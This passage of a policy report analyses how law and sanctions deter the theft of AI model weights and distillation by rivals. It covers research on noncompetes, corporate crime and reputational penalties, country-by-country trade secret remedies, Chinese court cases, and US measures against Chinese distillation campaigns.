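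Hussinger puts the increase at 21% to 23% for service companies in an industry with an average earlier rate of reporting. The paper's regressions seem to imply a smaller effect, about five percentage points more than in an industry where no company had reported secrets. Among manufacturers, the act mainly affected companies that had never mentioned trade secrets, especially in research-intensive industries. Patent applications didn't change significantly.

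A company can mention trade secrets in a filing without having more of them or guarding them better. Hussinger's sample also excluded private companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Laws that keep people in their jobs

Some state courts go further and accept the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, which PepsiCo used to keep a former manager from working at Quaker. The manager had no noncompete agreement with PepsiCo and had promised Quaker in writing not to reveal anyone else's secrets. A court that accepts the doctrine may therefore decide that the certificates careful AI companies ask recruits to sign are not enough.

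Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay (2018), in *Trade secrets and innovation*, followed 353,889 American inventors from 1976 to 2003, a period in which courts in Illinois, Washington, Utah and Iowa accepted the inevitable disclosure doctrine. They counted each inventor's patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. Two to four years after a court accepted the doctrine, this measure was 4–6% lower than it would otherwise have been. In Illinois, where PepsiCo sued, it fell by about 7% compared with seven other Midwestern states.

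The estimate depends on a small part of the sample, because only 23,527 inventors in the two-year comparison experienced a change in the rule. Contigiani and colleagues also report a fall of about 25% in state-level patents. That figure deserves little weight, because the same calculation shows a similar fall in states whose courts had rejected the doctrine, where patenting should not have changed.

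Inventors may also have stayed as productive while their employers kept more of their work secret. To check this, Contigiani and colleagues looked separately at products with few components, such as chemicals, which companies have less reason to keep secret instead of patenting. Citations per patent fell by about 5% for these products but hardly changed for complex ones such as computers. They concluded that secrecy explained only part of the decline, and thought inventors had less reason to do impressive work once it became harder to use it to get a better job.

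Noncompete agreements have a similar purpose, and Michigan made them enforceable in 1985, apparently by accident. An antitrust reform repealed a 1905 law that had banned them, and more than twenty pages of legislative analysis contain no mention of noncompetes. The change is a good natural experiment because it wasn't a response to anything Michigan's inventors were doing.

Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, followed 98,468 inventors who had obtained patents before the change, either in Michigan or in ten other states that didn't enforce noncompetes. Outside the car industry, the rate at which inventors changed employers fell by 19.8% in Michigan relative to the other states. The effect was larger for inventors who specialised in a narrow field, probably because most employers who wanted them were competitors of their current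 one.

The data miss job changes by inventors who don't obtain another patent at their new employer. The rule also became less strict in practice. Louis Rabaut, a Michigan lawyer, told Marx and colleagues that on a scale from one to ten, enforcement rose from one to eight right after the change, then fell to between four and six as judges grew tired of noncompetes.

Newer research covers many more changes in the law. *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) found that stricter enforcement of noncompetes led companies to spend more on research but reduced patents, job changes by inventors, and the number of new businesses. An earlier version, *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, used every state's changes between 1991 and 2014 and found that an average-sized increase in enforceability reduced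 citation-weighted patents by 16–19%.

Reinmuth and Rockall (2024) estimated that a typical increase in the enforceability of noncompete agreements reduces patents by 13% and inventors' mobility by 22%. Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz (2025), in *The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility*, found that stricter enforcement also reduced workers' earnings, including those of some workers in neighboring states.

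A state can therefore probably reduce the number of secrets employees take with them by making it harder for them to leave. But such a rule also restricts employees who would have taken nothing, and the evidence suggests that it makes the state less inventive.

### What deters corporate crime

Studies of corporate crime are more relevant to theft, because they concern companies that break the law. Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016), in *What Works?*, combined 80 results from 58 studies of laws, punishments, regulatory policy (which includes inspections) and combinations of measures. Of the measures used alone, only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies, and even this result varied with the type of study.

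They recommended a mix of measures similar to responsive regulation, an approach advocated by the criminologist John Braithwaite. Under this approach, regulators first try to persuade a company to comply, and penalize it if it won't.

Finding no significant effect of punishment doesn't show that punishment has no effect. The studies define corporate crime in different ways, and 3ie, an organisation that assesses policy research, gives the 2016 review a low confidence rating. 3ie gives a high rating to Simpson, Rorie and colleagues' *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014), the fuller review on which the 2016 one builds. Braithwaite's *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016) praises the reviewers' diligence but notes that the available studies had limitations for most of the tests.

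If inspections do work better than punishment, one likely reason is that they raise the chance of getting caught. An environmental inspector can visit a factory before anyone has complained, but no American agency routinely checks AI developers for their competitors' trade secrets. Prosecutors and courts usually depend on the victim to discover the theft.

Research on individual managers suggests that many rule out an act as wrong before they consider the penalty, which is another reason penalties might do little by themselves. In a 1996 experiment, managers and business students said how likely they would be to commit four types of corporate crime. The costs and benefits made almost no difference for people with strong moral objections, but people with weaker objections responded to the threat of legal penalties and other people's disapproval, and to conditions in the organisation.

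Smith, Simpson and Huang (2007), in *Why Managers Fail to Do the Right Thing*, tested similar ideas on American managers. The threat of legal action had no direct effect on how likely they were to break the law. It seemed to work indirectly, by affecting how wrong they thought an act was and what other consequences they expected. Obedience to authority also mattered, so a manager who wouldn't steal a rival's model on their own initiative might still help if the chief executive asked.

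Moral objections probably deter the copying of weights more than other kinds of copying. Most engineers would regard copying a competitor's weights as stealing. Far fewer seem to feel that way about distillation, and Musk told a court that AI companies generally practise it.

In the interviews described in *Corporate Crime Deterrence and Corporate Control Policies*, managers generally didn't think about deterrence when they made ethical choices at work. They thought of legal penalties when considering embezzlement, bribery or theft by employees, but not when considering crimes committed for the company. Copying a rival's weights resembles both kinds of crime. The engineer who takes the file would probably think of prison, but an executive who approves a suspiciously good training method might see it as an ordinary business decision.

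*Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* examined whether chief executives respond to penalties as economists would predict. Deterrence worked no better on those who owned their organisations, or ran them for profit, than on others. This casts some doubt on the earlier calculation that a founder would accept a much greater risk of getting caught than an executive with few shares, because real founders may not weigh gains against penalties so carefully.

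All this evidence has a weakness when applied to theft, because the experiments rely on what people say they would do, and people can refuse a hypothetical crime more easily than a real one that could save their company.

### How much reputation a thief would lose

Legal penalties alone may be too light to deter theft, so a lot depends on how customers, investors and staff would react to it. Their reaction seems to depend on whom the company has harmed.

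Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied 585 companies that the US financial regulator, the SEC, had pursued for misleading accounts between 1978 and 2002. They estimated how much market value each company lost because of damage to its reputation, meaning lower sales and higher costs of raising money and dealing with other businesses. They separated this from the losses due to legal penalties and the correction of the company's inflated share price. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, and the reputational loss was more than 7.5 times all the legal penalties combined.

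Pollution has very different consequences. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, examined 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 and documented fines for 148 of them, according to Mirova's summary of the study. Share prices fell when the news came out, but the losses were about the same size as the legal penalties, so little of the fall came from damage to reputation. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis with the original data and then with newer cases, and found no significant reputational loss in either.

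This is probably because customers and investors mostly punish harm to themselves. Investors who learn that a company has lied to them will want better terms or take their money elsewhere. People who live near a polluting factory may be just as angry, but most of them weren't buying from it, and its customers still get the same product.

An AI developer whose model is stolen by a rival is in much the same position as the factory's neighbours. It was never going to be an important customer of the thief, and the thief's actual customers may even get a better model. This suggests that the market penalty for stealing from a rival would be fairly small.

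Customers and investors could react more strongly to theft by an AI company. Businesses trust AI companies with confidential documents and source code, and might worry about a supplier that had stolen from another company. A company that sells a stolen model has also probably told its investors that it built the model itself. Those investors would then have the same grievance as investors in the 585 companies.

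The difference could decide whether theft is profitable. A thief that gives up its gain and pays exemplary damages in the same proportion as Phillips 66 would lose money on average only if its chance of getting caught were above 76%. If damage to its reputation costs it a further 7.5 times that legal bill, as after accounting fraud, the threshold falls to about 9%. At the 42% chance guessed earlier for weights, a company that cared only about money would steal if it faced just the legal bill, but not if it also faced the reputational loss.

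The true figure is probably closer to the one from the pollution cases. For Phillips 66, which owes $833 million, a reputational loss of 7.5 times that would be about $6.2 billion, or a fifth of its net worth. Fuel buyers seem unlikely to desert the company on that scale because it mistreated a small competitor. The multiple also comes from cases with small fines, so it may not apply to large awards.

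Wehrly's *CEJS Fellowship Summary* pointed out that legal penalties have to do more where the market does little to punish companies. Those penalties may not be well suited to deterring misconduct. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999), an earlier version of the pollution study, could explain very little of the variation in what companies paid. Larger companies didn't pay significantly more, so a typical penalty would have mattered less to them.

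### Applying this to AI developers

Of these findings, the ones about job changes probably apply best to AI companies. Frontier AI researchers are narrow specialists, like the inventors whom Michigan's noncompetes affected most, and they carry many algorithmic insights in their heads when they leave a company. If California began to enforce noncompetes, fewer insights would probably reach competitors there. But researchers could otherwise have lawfully used most of the knowledge that stayed behind, and they would probably earn less.

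The size of the effect is much harder to predict. Patents are a poor measure of progress at companies that keep their best methods secret. The inventors in these studies also worked in many industries, mostly decades ago, and few of them probably had offers like those leading AI researchers receive. A company that wants a researcher badly enough may pay them to wait out a noncompete, or may defend them in court.

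Harsher penalties for stealing weights would probably change little. An individual already faces up to ten years in prison for each offence, and the research on corporate crime gives no strong reason to think that a fifteen-year maximum would deter many more people. Raising the chance of getting caught seems more promising. A rule that developers keep records of how they trained each model might be the closest equivalent to a factory inspection, since an auditor could check the records against the chips and electricity used. None of these studies tested such a rule, and it would do nothing about stolen insights, because using them creates no mismatch between the records and the resources used.

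The evidence is least useful for predicting what a company will do if its managers think a stolen model would decide a race. The studies average over many people and companies with ordinary amounts at stake, whereas only a few companies are building frontier models, and one theft could matter a great deal. Managers whom no fine could deter might still refuse to steal on moral grounds. But an executive who believed a rival's victory would be a disaster for the world might decide that stealing the model was right.

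## How protection differs between countries

Most of the laws and penalties described so far are American. Other countries define a trade secret in much the same way, but they differ in how an owner can get evidence and how much a thief has to pay. Protection depends most on whether the victim's courts have power over the rival.

### Similar definitions, different remedies

The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS) requires members to protect trade secrets. It defines them by the same tests of secrecy, value and reasonable precautions as American law. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive copies this definition almost word for word, and the UK adopted it in 2018. China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have statutes with similar requirements. The weights of a frontier model should qualify as trade secrets in all these places, at least while they stay on guarded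 servers.

India is the exception because it has relied on contracts and on breach of confidence, a doctrine that English judges developed, rather than on a trade secrets statute. The Law Commission of India drafted a trade secrets bill in March 2024, but Parliament hadn't passed one by the end of 2025. Like California law, India's Contract Act generally voids noncompete agreements.

European law might be slightly stricter about distillation than American law. The EU Trade Secrets Directive allows reverse engineering of a lawfully acquired product, but its preamble makes an exception where a contract forbids it. A customer who agreed not to copy a model would therefore have a weaker defence in Europe than in the United States, where Henderson and Lemley doubt that standard website terms can make reverse engineering unlawful. The developer would still have to show that the customer had obtained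 a trade secret, not just ordinary answers from the model.

The table compares what can happen after a theft. Germany represents the EU because the directive leaves criminal law to each member state. The prison terms shown are only for trade secret offences, and laws against hacking or fraud could add to them.

| Country | Getting evidence from the accused | Longest prison term | Damages | Ruling on AI models |
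|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Broad discovery, if the complaint survives | 10 years; 15 for economic espionage | Up to three times the loss or gain | None known on stolen weights |
| Germany | Limited to specific items | 3 years; 5 in serious cases, such as use abroad | Compensation | A model can contain copies of song lyrics (2025) |
| UK | Disclosure of documents; search orders in strong cases | 14 years if it involves a foreign power; otherwise no specific offence | Compensation or the thief's profits | A model isn't a copy of the pictures it learned from (2025) |
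| Japan | Limited, but courts can presume that a thief used some secrets | 10 years | Compensation | None known |
| South Korea | Limited | 10 years; 15 if the secret goes abroad | Up to five times the loss | None known |
| Taiwan | Limited; prosecutors' searches help | 5 years; 10 for use abroad; 12 for key national technologies | Up to three times the loss | None known |
| India | Some disclosure; search orders | No specific offence | Compensation, though owners mostly seek injunctions | None known on stolen weights |
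| China | Limited, but the accused may have to prove its innocence | 10 years; 15 if for a foreign organisation | Punitive damages of up to five times the loss or gain | Copying a rival's model is unfair competition (2025) |

In the German and British cases, authors and picture owners objected to how developers had trained their models. Only the Chinese case involved a company that copied a competitor's model.

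Damages alone would deter very little theft in Germany, the UK or Japan because they often only cancel the thief's gain, though they can exceed it if the victim lost more than the thief made. South Korea's maximum damages would make theft unprofitable on average if the chance of getting caught were above 20%, and China's would do so above 17%. On paper, a Chinese court can punish a company more heavily than an American civil court can.

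### Why two Korean companies fought in Washington

Large penalties are of little use to an owner who can't prove the theft. In 2019 the South Korean battery maker LG Chem accused a domestic competitor, SK Innovation, of hiring its staff to get its trade secrets. Korean courts have nothing like American discovery, so LG took the case to the US International Trade Commission, an agency that can ban imports. The commission found that SK had destroyed evidence, and ruled against the company without deciding whether it had used every secret as alleged. In February 2021 the commission banned imports of some SK batteries for ten years. Two months later SK agreed to pay LG's battery business 2 trillion won, or about $1.8 billion.

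The battery dispute between LG and SK suggests that respectable firms do sometimes take each other's secrets, since SK is part of one of South Korea's largest business groups. It also shows that a company may pay a large sum to escape an import ban. The US International Trade Commission, which handled the case, probably couldn't help an AI developer whose stolen model ran on servers abroad, because a US appeals court held in 2015 that the commission's powers cover physical goods and not data that arrives over the internet.

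In Japan, if the owner proves that a competitor unlawfully acquired certain technical secrets and makes the kind of product those secrets are for, the court can presume that the competitor used them. This presumption would have been useful to Waymo, which knew about the downloads but could trace few of its secrets into Uber's products. It wouldn't have helped xAI, which couldn't show that OpenAI had acquired anything improperly.

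Taiwan gives employers more reason to prevent theft. A company can face a fine when an employee steals a secret in the course of work, unless it did its best to stop this. In December 2025 prosecutors charged the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chip equipment, with failing to prevent an employee from obtaining secrets of TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker, where the employee had previously worked. Under this rule, a new hire's signed promise not to bring confidential files would protect the employer less than it does in California.

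Taiwanese courts are also more willing to interfere with hiring. After Liang Mong-song, a former research manager at TSMC, joined its competitor Samsung, the courts barred him from working there until the end of 2015. A California judge would be very unlikely to do the same to an AI researcher.

### Two European differences that matter for AI

UK law might give a developer copyright in a model's weights, which US law probably doesn't. Under a British statute of 1988, if a computer generates a literary work without a human author, the author is whoever made the necessary arrangements. That could easily describe an AI company training a model. The company would still have to convince a court that billions of numbers are an original literary work, and the government has consulted on abolishing the rule. If the argument succeeded, the company could sue people who copied its weights, even after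 the weights had leaked.

English criminal law gives AI companies limited protection against model theft. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), the court held that a student who obtained an exam paper in advance had not stolen the information in it, because information was not property. Parliament created an offence of obtaining trade secrets in 2023, but it applies only where a foreign power is involved. An engineer who copied a model for another British company would have to be prosecuted for a different offence, such as computer misuse or fraud.

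The EU also places a legal duty on companies whose models could be stolen. Its AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to protect the models and the infrastructure that runs them against cyberattacks. A model falls into this category by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the act covers anyone who puts such a model on the EU market, wherever they have their headquarters, and that a voluntary code of practice on how to comply asks for extensive cybersecurity measures. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

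Such a fine would fall on the company that lost its model, not on the thief. It could still reduce theft, because better security makes an attempt more expensive and more likely to fail, and better records make it easier to identify the thief. The fine also doesn't depend on the thief being in a country whose courts cooperate.

### How China protects its own companies

Since 2019, China's main trade secret statute, the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, has made some thefts easier to prove than they are in the United States. If an owner has preliminary evidence that a competitor had access to its secret and is using something substantially the same, the competitor has to show that it did nothing wrong. China's Supreme People's Court confirmed in 2020 that algorithms, data and computer programs can be trade secrets.

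The latest version of the law took effect in October 2025. It forbids a company to obtain or use another company's lawfully held data through fraud, coercion or evading technical protections. Distillers who use false accounts seem to obtain data by fraud. A Chinese developer might therefore have a better claim against a Chinese distiller than OpenAI has against xAI, if a court accepted that a model's answers are the developer's data.

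Under a Chinese judicial interpretation of April 2025, trade secret theft becomes a crime once the loss or illegal gain reaches 300,000 yuan (about $42,000). Any theft of a frontier model would far exceed that threshold. In 2026 China's national market regulator, which can fine thieves without a lawsuit, replaced trade secret rules from the 1990s.

The most important Chinese decision for AI developers did not rely on trade secret law. Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, had a special effect that turned users and their surroundings into cartoons in real time. Douyin had trained the underlying model on characters drawn by artists, paired with real images, and had repeatedly adjusted the model's architecture and parameters (weights). A company called Yiruike later added a similar effect to its own app, B612.

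On 31 March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin on appeal, according to the National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025). The judges found that Douyin's and Yiruike's models had largely identical architecture and layer data. Yiruike produced no evidence of substantial differences, and the court concluded that the company had directly used Douyin's architecture and parameters without permission.

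The judges refused to protect the model under copyright law, and Henderson and Lemley expect American courts to do the same. The Chinese judges relied instead on Article 2 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, a general clause that requires businesses to act honestly. The court thought that Douyin's large investment in the model, and the money and competitive advantage it gained from it, deserved protection. It also found that Yiruike had violated the recognised business ethics of the AI industry. The Supreme People's Court later chose the ruling as a "typical case", an example for lower courts to consider, according to China IP Law Update.

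Under American trade secret law, a company probably isn't liable for using a rival's weights if it downloaded them after a leak had made them public. Article 2 doesn't require the model to be secret, so a Chinese court following the ruling could still ask whether the company had used a competitor's investment without permission. But the ruling concerned a small model that Yiruike copied for a phone app, and judges might hesitate to apply such a vague rule to weights that are already public.

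The largest Chinese award for trade secret theft went to the carmaker Geely, which had sued the electric car company WM Motor. Nearly 40 managers and engineers moved from Geely and its affiliates to WM, 30 of them immediately after resigning in 2016. Two years later, Geely discovered that WM had applied for 12 patents on chassis technology and named some of these people as inventors. The Supreme People's Court made this a typical case too, and the National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Designates Record-Setting Trade Secret Case* (2025) translates the court's summary.

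Geely asked for 2.1 billion yuan. The first court awarded 5 million, and in 2024 the Supreme People's Court raised this to about 640 million (around $88 million), according to Conventus Law. Most of the increase came from taking WM's profits and adding punitive damages of twice those profits for May 2019 to early 2022. WM also had to stop using the secrets, hand over or destroy the drawings, and tell its staff and suppliers about the judgment.

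In Geely's case against WM, the judges looked at the hiring as a whole and decided that WM had planned it to get Geely's technology. They also found that WM had obtained all the secrets in the case, while the first court had found that it took only some. In xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI, by contrast, Judge Lin went through eight recruits one by one and found too little against OpenAI in any of their stories. Geely had much better evidence, since WM had published some of the secrets in its own patent applications. But a Chinese court may also be more willing than an American one to infer a company's intentions from a pattern of hiring.

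Geely hasn't received any of the money because WM is insolvent. This is an example of Shavell's judgment-proof problem, though the size of the award may deter companies that could pay it.

Punitive damages are also still rare in China. Courts awarded them in 460 intellectual property cases in 2024, 44.2% more than a year earlier, according to the National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Work Report* (2025). The courts concluded 494,000 intellectual property cases that year, so about one in a thousand led to punitive damages, though many of the others probably involved no deliberate wrongdoing.

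### What foreign owners can expect there

Douyin and Geely are Chinese companies that won against other Chinese companies. Their victories suggest that a Chinese AI company would take a real legal risk if it copied another Chinese company's model, but they are weak evidence of how a court would treat an American developer.

Foreign owners of trade secrets sometimes win in Chinese courts. In January 2026 the Supreme People's Court upheld a decision for VMI, a Dutch maker of tyre-building machines, according to Bird & Bird's *China's Supreme People's Court orders ~ USD 28 million in damages*. VMI's competitor Safe-Run had to stop making and selling the machines that used VMI's secrets and destroy the documents containing them. In a related case, VMI also won the transfer of several patents. We can't infer from one success how often foreign companies lose, or how many never sue.

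The Chinese wind turbine maker Sinovel was the largest customer of the American company AMSC. In 2011 Sinovel obtained AMSC's control software from an AMSC engineer in Austria. AMSC spent years suing in China. In 2018 an American jury convicted Sinovel of trade secret theft, and Sinovel agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million. According to US prosecutors, AMSC lost more than $1 billion in share value and nearly 700 jobs because of the theft.

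A frontier developer would have a further problem in a Chinese court. Douyin won its case partly because its model had brought it money and a market advantage. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so it would struggle to argue that a Chinese competitor had taken its customers there. It could point to customers lost elsewhere, but a judge might consider that a matter for another country's courts.

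### When a government withdraws protection

The protection foreign owners receive also depends on their government's relations with the country concerned. Russian law lets the government authorise the use of a patent without its owner's consent, in the interests of defence and security, as long as the owner is compensated. In March 2022, after Western countries imposed sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine, a decree set this compensation at zero for owners from "unfriendly" states, which included the United States, the EU countries, the UK and Japan. Their patents remained formally valid.

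Politics can also affect whether courts enforce intellectual property rights. In March 2022, a Russian judge refused to enforce the British owner's rights in the cartoon character Peppa Pig, on the grounds that the UK had acted in an unfriendly way. An appeals court overturned the decision that summer.

The decree didn't cover trade secrets, but it shows that a government can suspend foreigners' rights within days, by a short order and without changing the main statute. A government that considered frontier AI vital to its security might do something similar for stolen models, or tell its prosecutors not to bring cases.

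International rankings are a limited guide to trade secret protection because they mostly measure the law as written. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a club of mostly rich countries, published a Trade Secrets Protection Index in 2014. It covers 37 countries from 1985 to 2010 and scores them on matters such as how they defined a trade secret, what remedies they offered and how owners could get evidence. The index also ends before the US act of 2016, the EU directive and China's main reforms.

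The US Trade Representative's annual Special 301 report lists countries whose protection of intellectual property the US government finds inadequate. The 2025 edition put China, India and Russia on its "priority watch list" and did not list the UK, Japan, South Korea or Taiwan. The report draws on complaints from American industry, and the government uses it in trade negotiations, so it is a better guide to what American companies object to than to how likely a thief is to be punished. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, publishes its own index, covering 55 economies.

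### How far American law reaches

American trade secret law applies to conduct abroad if the offender is an American citizen, resident or company, or if "an act in furtherance of the offense" took place in the United States. In Motorola's lawsuit against Hytera, the Seventh Circuit held in 2024 that the second condition applies to lawsuits between companies as well as to prosecutions, and that Hytera had met it by promoting its radios at American trade shows. Motorola could therefore claim Hytera's profits from worldwide sales, which formed the basis of the $407.4 million award.

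Motorola couldn't claim copyright damages on Hytera's foreign sales because it hadn't proved that Hytera copied its code in the United States.

The act would probably cover the worldwide business of a Chinese developer that used stolen weights and sold access to Americans. If the developer served only Chinese customers, the act might still apply if somebody copied the file from an American server. Some other countries' laws also cover conduct abroad. Since 2024, Japanese law has let owners who do business in Japan sue there over some thefts committed abroad. China's 2025 law covers unfair competition abroad that harms the Chinese market.

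But even when a court can hear a case, the winner may not be able to collect damages. Hytera paid only part of what it owed, even though it had American subsidiaries and wanted to keep selling radios. A developer with no property in the United States could ignore an American judgment, and its managers could avoid prison by staying away from countries that might extradite them.

In the United States, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023, requires the president to identify foreign individuals and companies that have knowingly taken part in, or benefited from, significant theft of American trade secrets that threatens national security or the economy. The president must then impose at least five sanctions from a list on each company involved, such as blocking its property or denying it export licences, unless a waiver is in the national interest.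 These sanctions don't require a lawsuit by the victim or a jury verdict.

The act fits the theft of model weights well but fits distillation less well. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* advises against using the act first, because nobody has settled whether a model's outputs can be trade secrets. It recommends starting with national security powers, which don't depend on that question.

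### The argument over Chinese distillation

The US government began to respond on 23 April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, accusing foreign entities "principally based in China" of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He promised to share information with American developers, help them coordinate and work with them on good defensive practice. His only commitment on penalties was to "explore a range of measures", according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Kratsios also conceded that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as Asia Times reported.

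A day earlier, a House of Representatives committee had approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, by 43 votes to none (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). The bill would give the government 180 days to identify who had carried out "model extraction attacks" and who had supplied the false accounts. The government would then have to publish a list of the attackers, and officials would have to vote on whether to add each one to the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed companies. The president could also choose to freeze the attackers' property.

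The bill is much narrower than a general ban on distillation. According to the official U.S. Congress text, training that follows a model owner's terms is legitimate and "fundamentally distinct" from an attack. The bill covers only "entities of concern" linked to foreign adversaries, so xAI could keep distilling OpenAI's models without breaking this law, even though it appears to have broken OpenAI's terms. The Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, supports the idea but wants changes so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research. In June 2026 the House Rules Committee (2026) received the bill's wording as a proposed amendment to other legislation.

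The accusations became more specific over the summer. In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that distillation was the core of these companies' development and that the Chinese government probably knew about it. They described a grey market of "transfer stations", resellers that disguise where requests come from. They also advised American developers to subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers.

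Some of the agencies' details are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and R1 came out in January 2025. This makes it harder to accept on the agencies' word that distillation is the "core" of these companies' work, though the accusation may still be true, since Anthropic and OpenAI have described similar conduct.

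*America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), from Fudan University, a leading Chinese university, gives a very different account. It describes distillation as an ordinary technique that American officials call theft only when Chinese companies use it. Its examples of Western distillation include Stanford's Alpaca and a similar model from Berkeley. It also cites Anthropic's use of pirated books, and Composer 2, a coding model that the American company Cursor built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and at first promoted without mentioning Kimi. In its view, American companies want the government to protect their investments, and Chinese progress comes mainly from Chinese engineering, such as DeepSeek's more efficient ways of handling long texts.

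The charge of double standards is partly fair. Alpaca's makers trained on a competitor's outputs without its permission, and Musk has admitted that xAI did too. Cursor is a poor example, because Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5 for others to build on. The article also mentions the allegation of fraudulent accounts but doesn't address it, and those accounts are the main difference between what Anthropic describes and what xAI has admitted.

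Chinese opinion isn't unanimous either. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan itself, saying Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". It also cites an interview where a former engineer at ByteDance, Douyin's owner, appeared to confirm that the practice is widespread.

CNAS tries to estimate how much the Chinese companies gained. It cites a calculation that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens (pieces of text). DeepSeek trained R1 on only about 6.4 billion tokens in the stage where a model learns to imitate good answers. CNAS says even a third of the total would be orders of magnitude more than R1 used, but it would be 8 to 21 times as much. DeepSeek also accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges. If its exchanges were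 of average length, it got 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens, less than R1 used in that stage.

CNAS accepts that nobody outside the companies can properly measure how much Chinese models benefit from distillation. An experiment would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, and would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models isn't enough to measure the benefit. Chinese models do best at science and coding, which could be because their developers distilled those skills or because they worked hardest on them.

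### Sanctions so far

The US administration has been slower to punish companies for distillation than to accuse them of it. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an official panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. By mid-October it still hadn't put any company on the list for distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Later that month, members of both parties introduced a bill for federal guidance on defending against distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

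Being on the list may not stop distillation. The government listed Z.AI in January 2025, under its other name Zhipu, for helping to modernise China's military. According to the September advisory, Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by the middle of 2026.

Export restrictions can badly damage a company that can't replace the supplies it loses. In October 2018 the United States put Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese maker of memory chips, on its export restriction list, and days later charged it with stealing secrets from the American company Micron. Jinhua lost its American equipment suppliers, and its plans for mass production stalled. An American judge acquitted it in February 2024. To list a company, the government needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the company threatens American interests. The government can therefore act much faster than a court, but it can also ruin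 a company that a court would clear.

The measure with the clearest effect on Chinese developers is a restriction on access to chips, rather than a penalty for distillation. Since 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department has required licences to limit Chinese companies' access to large numbers of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Z.AI has already missed its planned date for a new model, partly because American developers have become better at blocking distillation.

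### Which terms change at a border

By the earlier inequality, a company that steals a model gains on average when p, its chance of getting caught, is below G / (G + L), where G is its gain if it isn't caught and L is its loss if it is. All three depend on whether the company and its victim are in the same country.

A victim may be about as likely to notice a theft by a foreign company as by a domestic one, and Anthropic could describe the Chinese campaigns in detail. The biggest difference is the chance that proof leads to a penalty. Take the company that would gain $2 billion if it escaped a penalty or lose $20 billion if it didn't, and a victim with a 42% chance of noticing and proving the theft. If both are in the same country, the company can expect to lose $7.2 billion by stealing. If the victim has only a 10% chance of enforcing a judgment abroad, the chance of a penalty falls to 4.2%,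 and the company can expect to gain about $1.1 billion. Theft would become unprofitable only if the chance of enforcement were at least 22%.

Employees of a Chinese company are also less likely to expose a theft from an American company than employees of an American rival would be. An xAI engineer who found OpenAI's weights on xAI's servers could call a lawyer or the FBI, or take a job at OpenAI. A Chinese engineer who reported a theft to American officials might get into serious trouble at home.

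The loss L varies between foreign companies. Alibaba's shares trade in New York and it has customers in many countries, so American sanctions could hurt it badly. A young company with Chinese investors and customers has less to lose. Its reputation may hardly suffer if people at home share Fudan's view that the accusations are hypocritical. Whether a company counts as domestic is therefore a matter of degree, and a multinational based abroad may be easier to deter than a local start-up.

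G is probably larger for a Chinese developer, because it can't use some of the lawful alternatives. It can't open a Claude account in its own name, and it will have more trouble hiring researchers from San Francisco or renting the best chips. The November rule could reduce the value of stolen weights, since a company needs chips to run them. But the rule makes distillation more attractive, because the American developer's servers do some of the computing.

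Sanctions could help deter distillation without the help of a foreign court, but only if they depend on what a company does. The November rule applies to Chinese companies whether or not they distil, so a company that gave up distillation would get no chips in return. The phased sanctions that Just Security proposes would let a company avoid the next stage by closing its false accounts and proving that it had stopped distilling.
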